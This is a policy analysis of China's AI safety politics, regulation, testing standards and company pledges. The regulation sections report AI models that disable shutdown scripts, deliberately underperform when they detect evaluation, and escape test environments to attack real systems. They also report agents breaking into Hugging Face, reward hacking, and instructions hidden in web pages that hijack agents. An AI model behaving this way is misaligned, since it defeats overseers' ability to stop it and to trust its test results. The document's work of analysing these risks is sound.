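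The case has grown stronger since MIRI and Tse first made it. Paul Triolo attended the Shanghai conference in 2025 and 2026 and saw a marked change between the two. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), he called Xi's remarks on safety "groundbreaking" and recounted a leading safety researcher's joke that the remarks "could have been written by me". CISS, the security studies centre at Tsinghua University that Fu Ying leads, sees a consensus forming among the heads of AI laboratories in both countries. It cites Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai, who have talked publicly about preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026) concluded that China no longer needs convincing about the risks,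 but that its officials need persuading that AI safety is not another name for holding China back.

Self-interest is probably the best argument on this side. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) pointed out in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that a dangerous model from a Chinese laboratory would cause China's leaders more trouble than a foreign one, because the government already blocks many foreign products. The Communist Party also values control above almost everything else, which gives it an obvious reason to dislike AI systems that nobody controls.

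### The case that the talk serves other ends

Sceptics also start from the party's desire for control, but they reach a different conclusion. Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, gives the fullest version of their argument in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026). Lee argues that Americans are weighing safety against speed, while the Chinese are weighing control against speed. Americans ask what a model might do and whether it could escape human oversight, whereas the party's immediate worry is that the spread of AI will loosen its hold on information, data and social order.

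Her main evidence is an essay that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published in September 2026 in a journal affiliated with the internet regulator. Chen named six categories of AI risk and put political security first. He feared that hostile forces would use fake audio, fake video and automated accounts to wage "public-opinion warfare", and that a convincing fabrication about a senior leader could set off unrest. He proposed stronger party leadership, tighter governance of online information, better monitoring of risks and more domestic technology, but not slower AI development.

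Lee then asks who in the Chinese state has power over AI, and whose control Xi means when he calls for human control. The security ministry and the internet regulator push for control, while the planning commission and the industry ministry push for speed, under a national programme that aims for more than 90% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2030. People who worry mainly about frontier risks work in a few laboratories and universities. They have some support from the science ministry, but Lee thinks they have far less authority than either of the larger camps. She also finds little sign in the army's published doctrine that anyone there wants restraint.

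Alex Colville of China Media Project bases a similar view on the tests that Chinese models must pass. The March 2025 standard requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. One set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standard, treats efforts to preserve Uyghur culture as a threat to national unity. Colville asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Two gave none and instead praised the government's work for ethnic minorities. He added that some safety researchers count AI that helps authoritarian governments shape public opinion as a catastrophic risk in itself, so a model could pass a Chinese safety test by becoming more dangerous in that sense.

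Others have heard much the same from people in China or inferred it from Chinese policy. Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the same Shanghai conference as Triolo, reported that contacts close to the regulators define safety in practice as security and control of information, and pay comparatively little attention to chemical, biological or nuclear misuse. He also reported that developers treat safety as compliance with the rules. In *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, published in the French journal *Le Grand Continent*, Puel (2026) argued that China's AI race is inseparable from the need to preserve the party's control.

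Sceptics also suspect that China wants prestige. In July 2026, the day before Xi spoke in Shanghai, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization there. None of them was a major Western democracy. Observers quoted in Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026) saw this as a deliberate attempt to create a parallel, China-led track for governing AI. A country that wants to lead such a body has to sound responsible, whatever its leaders privately think about the risk of losing control of AI.

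Another possible motive is bargaining. The request Graylin heard most often in Shanghai was for Washington to take Chinese companies off its blacklists. Several people also told him that American chip controls make AI less safe, because laboratories short of computing power will skimp on testing. They may be right, but the argument also serves China's interests, since the chips that run safety tests can train stronger models. Graylin himself set out the sceptics' case that each Chinese offer would require Washington to give up something real and Beijing to give up little. He judged it "right about motive but wrong about consequence", because an agreement might be useful to the United States even if China signed it for selfish reasons.

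A more elaborate suspicion is that China, being slightly behind, warns of danger so that the United States will slow down. China's response to an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, counts against this. The essay, published on 12 September 2026, called for slower AI development. If Beijing's warnings were meant to slow American laboratories, it should have welcomed the essay. Instead, the foreign ministry called it "fearmongering", and the state newspaper Global Times called it a "Cold War script".

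Amodei had, however, made that rejection easy. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, note that he also wanted tighter chip controls on China and a crackdown on distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, to protect the American lead. They found that the official replies dealt overwhelmingly with how he had talked about China and barely touched on the idea of slowing down. Earlier that summer, in June and July, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had all said that safety might require a slower pace. Chinese media gave them some coverage, but the government made no statement. That silence is stronger evidence about its motives, because a government that wanted an American slowdown could easily have encouraged one then.

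Chinese commentators have the same suspicion of the United States. Experts interviewed for the Global Times report *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) said that Americans who want to slow down AI and those who refuse to stop both aim to contain China.

### The case for mixed motives

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment has for years described China's motives as mixed. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, found that safety had moved up Beijing's list of priorities but remained tied up with geopolitical competition and technological progress. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, described Chinese AI policy as cycling between control and growth, depending on how China's leaders see their country's technology and economy. The 2023 rules on generative AI fit this pattern. The draft was strict,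 but the final version gave development equal weight at a time when the government wanted growth after the pandemic. If the cycle continues, China's concern about safety could be real and still give way when its leaders lose confidence in the country's technology or economy.

This view divides "China" into people with different worries and different amounts of power. It would explain why Graylin and Triolo gave such different reports after spending the same week in Shanghai. Graylin relied on developers and on contacts close to the regulators, while Triolo concentrated on the research institutes that evaluate models. Lee's account also fits this view, because she accepts that the frontier-risk community exists and that companies' safety work is real. She disagrees with the Carnegie researchers mostly over how much influence that community has.

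One document shows the mixture. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that very advanced AI might escape human control, but ranked the problem as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon.

All of this is inference about what a few top leaders believe. When China Media Project asked Sheehan what China's leaders understand about AI, he said "we don't really know". He suggested looking at whom they listen to, such as Yao, who has received a personal letter from Xi and become a vocal advocate of action on AI safety.

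### CnAISDA, a test case

Yao and his colleagues are also the best test case for how far scientists' worries spread. Singer and colleagues, who studied CnAISDA through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents, found that it had no single founder. A small group, mostly at Tsinghua University and with good contacts abroad and in government, wanted a Chinese counterpart to the safety institutes that Britain and the United States announced in November 2023. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists publicly welcomed the idea. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up their own institutions, and websites appeared claiming to represent China's institute.

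The network that won debuted at a side event of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. MIRI dates the network's founding to June 2025, the month Carnegie published its study. Fu Ying wrote that the network had government support. Singer and colleagues found the claim credible but could not establish which ministry had provided the support. They guessed that it might be the planning commission.

CnAISDA can represent China in meetings with foreign institutes, advise the government and give its experts a platform. It does not test models itself, although some of its member institutions do. As of June 2025 it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas the British institute had started with £50 million a year and over 100 people. It used Tsinghua's telephone number and address, and its website was only in English. Its English name puts safety before development, the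 reverse of the order in its Chinese name.

The initiative CnAISDA circulated in Paris was bolder than most government texts. It called for scientific agreement on red lines and for the means to curb the spread of dangerous models. Here too, the English version is firmer than the Chinese. The English version proposes to "set early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version calls for early warning about such systems but does not mention thresholds, the part an outsider could check.

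Singer and colleagues still thought the launch was significant. France and India had announced their own institutes a few weeks earlier without discussing whether advanced AI would be hard to control, so China's network was taking up a subject that others were dropping. The network also showed that Beijing was willing to discuss frontier AI outside the UN, its usual forum. The people behind it seemed sincerely worried, and Xi's instructions to the Politburo in April 2025 suggested that they might be persuading him.

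The same study doubted their influence at home. It concluded that the government had probably backed CnAISDA mainly as "a passport" to global discussions. The association gave China a voice abroad without imposing new requirements on Chinese developers, at a time when the leadership's priority was growth. As an early test, the study proposed watching whether top leaders engaged with frontier safety at the Shanghai conference in July 2025 and whether concrete commitments followed.

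CnAISDA hosted the conference's first plenary session on AI safety, where the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned about chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. The conference also issued an action plan with detailed safety proposals, but Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the event found it unclear how anyone would carry them out. Leaders had engaged without committing to much. That October, Elmgren, Singer and Guest, who also wrote the Carnegie study, still saw obstacles to turning the association's ambition into influence (*Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, 2025).

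Since then its member institutions have gained more than the association, much as the Carnegie study predicted. In March 2026 Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, chaired the first meeting of a new AI safety group in the national standards system. Concordia AI reported that he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to explore recognising each other's test results. His position gives a scientist interested in frontier risks a formal role in writing standards. But one of his four vice-chairs is from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, so the group may spend much of its time on other kinds of anquan.

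By July 2026, Triolo thought foreigners had been wrong to keep asking where China's safety institute was. He saw a network in which Shanghai AI Lab builds the technical tools for testing models, while researchers in Beijing work out which risks to test for. But he found little public evidence that the lab could demand access to another developer's model before release, or that its findings affected whether regulators approved one. The lab also builds its own models, which gives it a conflict of interest in judging its competitors. Seventeen months after the Paris summit, the people behind CnAISDA had better access to the state but still had no power to block a model's release.

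### What the count of safety papers shows

Chinese research on frontier safety has grown quickly, and people who think China is serious often cite this growth. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 technical papers a month on average over six months, a substantial share of them from just 11 research groups. In his TIME article, Tse wrote that output more than doubled in the year to mid-2025. According to Thorbecke, the 2026 edition of Concordia AI's report, published on 14 July, found that the monthly number of papers rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. The two increases would mean that output more than tripled in about two years, if Concordia AI used the same criteria throughout.

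The count depends on where the criteria draw the line between ordinary research on reliable software and frontier safety. The 2024 edition included work on making language models forget dangerous knowledge, on misuse in biology and chemistry, and on testing models for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness". These subjects are close to what foreign researchers mean by severe risks, so the count does more than relabel research on censorship. However, Concordia AI promotes the field it is measuring, and another organisation might draw the line elsewhere. The choice of months can also affect the result, because a six-month average smooths out the rush before conference deadlines, while a comparison between two particular months does not.

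A raw count also needs a baseline. If all Chinese research on AI grew by 60% in those ten months, safety's share of it did not grow. Careful and hasty studies count equally, and the total doesn't show whether any company changed a model because of what the researchers found.

Papers are better evidence about scientists than about the state. They support the claim that many Chinese researchers take severe risks seriously, or at least that they can build careers on the subject, which a hostile government could easily prevent. Sceptics such as Lee can accept all the figures and still object that the ministries with power over AI did not write the papers.

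### Observations that would separate the readings

Economists and political scientists use the term "costly signal" for an action that would be too burdensome for someone who didn't mean it. A speech about human control of AI is easy to give. A government frightened of AI would give one, and so would a government that wanted approval at the UN or looser chip rules, so the speech barely helps an observer tell them apart.

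Warnings aimed at a Chinese audience are slightly better evidence of sincere concern, because they earn China less credit abroad. In January 2026 People's Daily published a dialogue with Zeng Yi about why the world is paying attention to superintelligence. *Qiushi*, the party's leading theory journal, went further on 16 November, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Until then, such language had come mostly from academics. The post cautioned that the article may express the journal's own view, and noted that the article doesn't call for slowing down.

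Eleven days later, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website repeated that AI must stay under human control. For practical cooperation, it suggested that countries start with less sensitive subjects: climate warnings, public health monitoring, disaster relief and everyday services. Cooperation on these subjects would not test whether China is willing to make concessions to reduce severe risks.

Sacrifices at home would be far more informative, particularly if they brought China no diplomatic credit. If a regulator held back a leading Chinese model because tests showed it could help someone make a biological weapon, and did not advertise the decision abroad, then prestige, bargaining and political censorship could not explain the decision. A law that let an independent body inspect any developer's model before release would also be informative. So would a large allocation of computing power to safety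 tests, because Chinese laboratories are short of chips and would have to give up training time. If China is serious, it should take some of these steps before a disaster forces it to. If scientists are really concerned but the government is only weakly so, the steps should come slowly, or in a rush after an accident in China.

However, cost alone doesn't show China's motive. In July 2026 Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Beijing was considering tighter controls on exports of its most advanced models, and by late October Concordia AI was explaining new Chinese export controls on AI to its readers. Such controls could be expensive for Chinese laboratories, which increasingly depend on foreign customers. A government might impose them to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, or equally to keep valuable technology from competitors. Beijing's stated reasons for refusing a particular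 export would reveal more about its motive than the existence of the rules does.

The talks with Washington also offer evidence of China's motives. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) argues that Americans can't take Chinese officials' word that they are testing for a danger, but that a detailed conversation often reveals whether the other side has thought hard about it. Officials who can discuss how their tests fail have probably run some. Sheehan also thinks it would be a bad sign if they offered safety only in exchange for chips. Xi's call for more coordination on AI risks in November 2026, three days after the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls, is mildly encouraging on that point, though he had plenty of other reasons to keep the meeting friendly.

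The incident channel will be a harder test of China's motives once it is running. Reporting an accident in a Chinese laboratory would embarrass the party in front of its main rival, so a government that cared mainly about its image would be tempted to hide the accident.

Chinese scholars ask the United States for the same kind of evidence. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua's security centre, Dong Ting argued that what Washington calls AI safety relies mostly on American standards for American products. Her complaint is a useful check on the sceptics, because a test of sincerity that the American government would also fail doesn't show how Chinese leaders differ from American ones.

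Foreigners are least likely to see the most convincing signals, because a government that wants no credit for an action has little reason to announce it. Lee cites press reports that DeepSeek tests its models for frontier risks and does not publish the results. The testing might be a costly precaution taken for its own sake, but nobody outside the company can tell how thorough it is or whether a bad result has ever delayed a release.

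## Whether China's rules cover severe AI risks

A company must register a chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before it can legally launch it to the Chinese public, and this requirement is usually what people have in mind when they say that China regulates AI strictly. However, the binding rules mostly concern the content a model produces, and the documents that cover loss of control in any detail are advisory. China has no publicly known test for weapons knowledge or loss of control that a model must pass before release.

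### What the rules require

The table starts with the rules that demand most of a developer.

| Instrument | What a developer must do | Who checks | Penalty | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures (August 2023) | Assess and register a service before launch; stop and report illegal output | CAC and its provincial offices | Warning, order to correct, suspension of the service | Political content; also discrimination, privacy and copyright |
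| Labelling rules (September 2025) | Put visible labels on AI-made content and hidden ones in the file data | CAC, industry ministry, police, broadcasting regulator | Whatever existing laws provide | Deception of the public |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law (January 2026) | Nothing new that is specific to AI | CAC, police and other agencies | Up to 10 million yuan for the gravest breaches of the law's general duties | Hacking, data leaks, banned content |
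| National standards on AI safety | Mostly voluntary, but companies follow them in order to register | The company itself, then the CAC | None directly; a poor result can hold up registration | Mainly political content and consumer harm |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Nothing compulsory | Nobody, formally | None | All of these, plus loss of control |

The generative AI measures set no fines of their own, but a company that ignores an order to correct a fault can lose permission to run its service. The Cybersecurity Law has the largest fines in the table but adds the least on AI. Its new AI clause directs the state to support AI research, improve ethical rules and strengthen risk monitoring. Concordia AI concluded that the clause creates no binding duties for developers and does not directly address the use of AI in cyberattacks.

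Recent rules and enforcement mostly concern harm to consumers and public order. Regulations on human-like AI services took effect in mid-July 2026, according to the Chinese bulletin *网信产业动态周报* (2026). They forbid AI partners for minors, though AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* judged that the government still encourages companion services in principle. The police cases listed for June in the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) involved online rumours made with AI and a fake police interview generated to attract customers.

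Courts can also make a developer pay after something goes wrong. Under a new opinion from the Supreme People's Court, the provider of a software model is liable for harm only if it was at fault (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). According to the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. That gives companies a reason to be careful with AI agents, but compensation is a poor remedy for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

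China has no general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced plans for one in 2023, but the legislature's later plans have been vaguer, and Concordia AI did not think such a law was an urgent priority. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who leads one of two groups of scholars drafting model laws, wants the State Council to have explicit authority to suspend the development or deployment of AI that threatens human survival. His proposal suggests that no existing law clearly grants this authority. His group's latest outline would also require developers to assess and prevent catastrophes caused by loss of control. Zhou admits that Chinese lawyers do not agree that the country needs a comprehensive AI law now.

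### One model's route to release

A Chinese company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public does not need the CAC's permission to train the underlying language model, because the generative AI measures exempt research and development that the public cannot use. It may need an ethics review. Lee mentions trial rules for these reviews, which the science ministry issued jointly with other departments. The rules require outside experts to re-examine certain projects, including highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety or health is at risk. A chatbot is more likely to qualify under another item on the same list, algorithms that can mobilise public opinion. In either case, the review depends on a committee's judgement, and the rules prescribe no particular test.

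Before launch, the company has to do its own assessment of the service. It follows a technical document that TC260 published in February 2024 and later developed into a national standard. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of core socialist values, discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medicine.

Under the 2024 document, testers ask the model at least 1,000 questions from the company's bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. A second bank holds at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those sampled. A third contains legitimate questions, many about China's political system, history and culture, and the model may refuse no more than 5%, so a developer can't pass by making it refuse everything sensitive.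 The company must also check samples of its training data for illegal material.

The company submits its results to the CAC's provincial office, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling data. Officials there can test the model themselves before passing the application to the CAC's headquarters in Beijing. Once the service is registered, the company can launch it, but must label the output, handle complaints and correct the model when it produces something illegal.

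No test with a pass mark specifically covers weapons or loss of control. The 2024 document advised providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including deception, self-replication and misuse for cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. But as Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI said in *AI Policy in China*, it had no concrete testing requirements for these risks, and the first draft of the national standard, published that May, did not specify them.

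The questions the model should refuse could still include one about making a nerve agent. But a refusal shows only how the model answers an ordinary user, not whether it has the knowledge or whether someone could get at that knowledge by retraining it. This gap is serious in China because many companies there publish their models' weights. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) acknowledges that people can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and that the developer can't then repair every copy. The generative AI measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they don't clearly cover a company that only posts its weights online.

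Registration also comes too late to prevent some kinds of loss of control. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during an evaluation, not while serving the public. A Chinese laboratory could run the same evaluation before applying to register anything. Laws against hacking would apply after a break-in, but the CAC would have had no occasion to examine the agents beforehand.

Ng pointed out in 2024 that regulators could use the existing system for severe risks if they became concerned. For example, they could require companies to check in the self-assessment whether their models help with biological weapons. That would take much less effort than a new law, but the CAC has not publicly done it. In September 2026, Lee still thought developers worried more about breaking rules on politically sensitive content than about any future threshold for dangerous capabilities.

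### Loss of control in three versions of the Framework

TC260 has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, and each has treated loss of control as a nearer danger than the one before. Version 1.0 described a risk that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. Geopolitechs described that version as more like a "declaration" of goals and principles.

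Version 2.0 of the Framework, released in 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) interpreted this version as a sign of growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, six days before the AI talks in New York. It worked under the CAC's guidance, with drafting help from the CAC's own data and technology centre, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The new version lists disobedience among the ordinary defects of models, in the same section as hallucination. To complete a task, a model may break rules, take unauthorised permissions and resources, deceive its testers, hide its abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

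A box in the text gives examples from industry reports. Some models kept working after users told them to stop, by altering or disabling the shutdown script. Others noticed that they were being evaluated and deliberately did worse. Others escaped from their isolated environment and broke into real external systems to get better test scores, which closely resembles the attack on Hugging Face. TC260 comments that such behaviour creates new problems for interrupting AI and for the validity of safety tests. In the section on cyberattacks, it adds that an agent pursuing a legitimate goal may form the intention to attack on its own.

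The preface goes further, stating in the English version that MIRI quotes that AI already shows a trend towards "recursive self-improvement", meaning that it helps to make itself more capable, and that its development may exceed "human anticipation and control".

The Framework's proposals are much less specific than its warnings. Its principle on loss of control repeats, nearly word for word, Xi's July call for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. On catastrophic risks, the opening chapter calls for active study of norms that everyone could accept. The same paragraph makes innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务).

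### From advice to standards

None of the Framework's passages on loss of control has publicly become an enforceable standard, but they could still influence regulators. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said that version 3.0 is not mandatory but serves as a benchmark that regulators may follow when overseeing AI products. Similarly, the 2024 technical document was not a law, but companies largely followed it in their legally required self-assessments.

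The officials and experts who presented version 3.0 described three layers of checking, in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out reviews and spot checks. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reported that one of them, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre, said China urgently needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of models' safeguards. If regulators don't yet test safeguards routinely, they are unlikely to test routinely for deception, which is harder to test for.

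Writing such tests would fall largely to the AI safety working group that TC260 set up in March 2026 under Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab. Its mandate includes proposing a structured system of AI safety standards. TC260 had published a plan for such a system in January 2025, based on version 1.0 of the Framework, and by spring 2026 it had not updated the plan to match version 2.0. Despite Zhou's interest in frontier risks, the priorities that TC260 published for 2026 are more conventional. Concordia AI lists them as:

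- classifying and grading the security of AI applications;
- assessing the maturity of organisations' AI security;
- human-like interactive services;
- agent safety;
- AI safety guardrails;
- data security and personal information.

Loss of control is most likely to enter the standards through work on agent safety. Agent safety became urgent in early 2026 because of OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers, where it can run commands and open files. In February the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that some versions were insecure. In March the national cybersecurity emergency team warned of malicious plug-ins and of instructions hidden in web pages that could trick the agent into leaking data. The Ministry of State Security followed with a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". TC260 then drafted a guide to using OpenClaw safely, from installation to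 removal, and work was already under way on a national standard for agent security.

TC260 has also published a 90-page report on agents, identifying 11 threats. According to AI Safety in China, most are near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but the remedies include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. These controls would also help against more serious failures, because an agent that has few permissions and can be interrupted at any moment will do less damage, whether a hacker has hijacked it or it has gone wrong by itself. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) described the government as turning its principles on human control into concrete rules for agents, so that users can still decide what an agent does.

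Such rules would not stop a laboratory from training a dangerous model. They would also do little about biological weapons, because an attacker may need only answers from a model. TC260's emergency guidelines tell organisations how to classify and respond to AI security incidents, but do not explicitly address frontier risks.

### Why a state think tank ranked loss of control low

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, has given the clearest official reasoning for leaving loss of control until later. In November 2025 it published a report on AI safety that proposed ranking risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. CAICT rated data leaks by chatbots in certain industries a medium priority because they are likely and the technology is mature, even though the harm is relatively small. It rated loss of control over AGI medium-to-low. It accepted that the harm would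 be very severe but thought it unlikely in the near term because the technology was immature, and recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

The method is reasonable for deciding where inspectors should spend their time this year, but it works badly for a danger that could be sudden and irreversible, because a low probability now is no reason to put off preparations that take years. CAICT partly concedes this by calling for preparation.

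CAICT's published tests had also been moving away from severe risks. Its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, covered models' "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", but the update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination, as ChinAI noted. The November report found that Chinese tests in general focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions. CAICT's revised benchmark of February 2026 listed loss of control again, but the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the list.

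The ranking may no longer represent official opinion. Nine months later, on 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, deputy director of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, told a press conference that the danger was rapidly moving from "generating harmful content" to "autonomously carrying out actions". She cited frontier models that had escaped their test environments and attacked real systems, and urged high vigilance against an extreme loss of control. Guangming Online's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reported her remarks. By CAICT's own method, the incidents she described should raise the ranking, because it had depended heavily on the harm seeming unlikely in the near term.

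Wang's speech is good evidence that the main regulator now considers loss of control a risk. It is weaker evidence that the regulator is concerned about weapons. She said that AI makes it easier to enter fields such as biology and genetics, but she presented this as a danger to research ethics and did not mention biological weapons. One of her five categories of risk was the "technological hegemony" of certain countries, which is unrelated to what models might do by themselves.

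Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has also asked for more than the current rules provide. In September he called for China to quickly build a comprehensive system to control AI risks. China Daily reported his call in *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), under a line about technology outpacing existing laws. Since Chen's main worry is political security, a new system might begin with more censorship.

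Regulators need people with specialised skills to test for severe risks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both China and the United States, meaning that regulators lack these skills and the organisations that know most about testing models often have no power to regulate. Zhou's working group might narrow the gap in China, since it brings his laboratory together with CAICT and bodies that work for the police and the cybersecurity authorities.

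### Signs that the rules reach severe risks

The most convincing sign that China's rules cover severe risks would be a regulator delaying a release because of a model's dangerous capabilities. The nearest case so far is GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that is unusually good at finding security flaws. Z.ai held back the weights because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. No order from the CAC is publicly known, so the delay is evidence of the company's own caution. It also shows that a Chinese developer can postpone a release for safety reasons, which would make it harder for regulators to argue that requiring such delays is impractical.

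A change in the registration tests would be easier for outsiders to observe. TC260 could add questions on biological and chemical weapons to the national standard, with a pass mark. It could also require testers to try to remove the model's safeguards as well as count its refusals. It could turn the loss-of-control examples in version 3.0 into tests of whether a model shuts down when instructed and whether it behaves differently when there is no sign that it is being checked. The CAC would then have to refuse registration to models that failed.

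The rules would also have to apply earlier. Requiring companies to test models before publishing their weights would close the gap for open models, and requiring them to report serious incidents during training or evaluation would cover accidents like the one at Hugging Face. Chinese regulators already know how to make companies test a model thousands of times before launch, so they could add these requirements without building a new system.

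## Whether Chinese AI companies act on their pledges

Some of the Chinese companies that signed the AI Safety Commitments in December 2024 now publish more about risk, and one, Z.ai, has delayed a release for safety reasons. But tests in 2026 found that leading Chinese models would help with cyberattacks. That doesn't necessarily break the pledge, because the signatories never promised to hold back a model found to be dangerous.

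### The Chinese pledge beside the Seoul one

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The organisers had approached Chinese companies too, but only Zhipu AI, now known outside China as Z.ai, signed. Seven months later, 17 Chinese companies, including Z.ai, endorsed their own list of commitments. Singer (2025) compared the two lists in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*. He found the promises so similar, sometimes word for word, that he thought the Seoul text had directly inspired the Chinese one.

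| Subject | AI Safety Commitments, December 2024 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Attack models on purpose ("red-teaming") to find severe threats | Same |
| Transparency | Tell governments and the public about models' abilities, limits and risks | Same |
| Internal structures | Set up bodies within the company to keep frontier models secure | Same |
| Research | Study the risks of large models further | Same |
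| Red lines | No equivalent | Set thresholds for the worst risks and say what the company will do if a model crosses one |
| Data and infrastructure | Detailed security requirements | Less detailed |
| Open source | Adopt suitable safety measures for open-source projects | No equivalent |

The biggest difference is that the Chinese list has no red lines, so a company that has signed only that list can find in testing that a model gives real help with weapons and still release it without breaking its pledge. Singer suggested that Beijing wanted to look welcoming to AI after its crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic, and that red lines might have seemed too restrictive.

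The Chinese pledge has more official backing than most industry promises in the West. The alliance of AI companies that led the effort takes guidance from the industry ministry, and CAICT, the ministry's think tank, announced the pledge. An earlier pledge, which the same alliance drew up in 2019 and 2020, helped lay the foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Signatories in 2024 therefore had some reason to expect that regulators would one day enforce their promises, though regulators have not publicly done so for severe threats.

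### What the signatories have published

Z.ai has the longest public record. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asks outside reviewers to grade AI companies' safety practices. According to its *AI Safety Index Report* (December 2025), Z.ai and xAI had disclosed more about how they assess risks than in the previous edition, joining Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The reviewers thought that the companies as a group neglected key categories of risk, that their tests were weak evidence of what they were supposed to measure, and that their external reviews were far from independent.

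Z.ai then released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and advertised the model's coding scores, but published no results on its cyber abilities, safeguards or resistance to hijacking. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, recorded these gaps in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The gaps are hard to reconcile with a promise of transparency about capabilities and limits.

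Z.ai did better with GLM-5.3 two months later. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that the company published the model's scores for finding security flaws alongside those of American models, and delayed releasing the weights by two weeks while it finished safety evaluations and security work. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed that no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as its public reason for delaying an open release. Publishing the scores also helped Z.ai commercially, since a high score for finding security flaws attracts customers as well as warning them of the risk.

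DeepSeek reportedly tests for frontier risks without publishing the results, which would meet the promise to test but not the promise of transparency. The company has disclosed some of its safety work, however. In October 2026 Concordia AI described how DeepSeek tries to stop its agents from reward hacking, which means getting the expected result by breaking the rules of the task. Concordia AI also covered a new safety department at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which is the kind of internal structure the pledge refers to. Outside testers have concentrated on DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, so much less is known about what most of the 17 companies have done.

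Western companies have published more, but they have not all kept their pledges either. The number of AI companies with a published frontier safety framework more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). In Seoul, xAI promised to say what it would do if a model crossed a threshold. Its framework has numerical thresholds, but the Future of Life Institute found that it does not specify how crossing one would trigger action. Meta's framework does prescribe action, but only at a level of risk that the institute considered too high. These cases complicate the argument that DeepSeek's unpublished tests prove Chinese bad faith.

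### A Chinese framework with red lines

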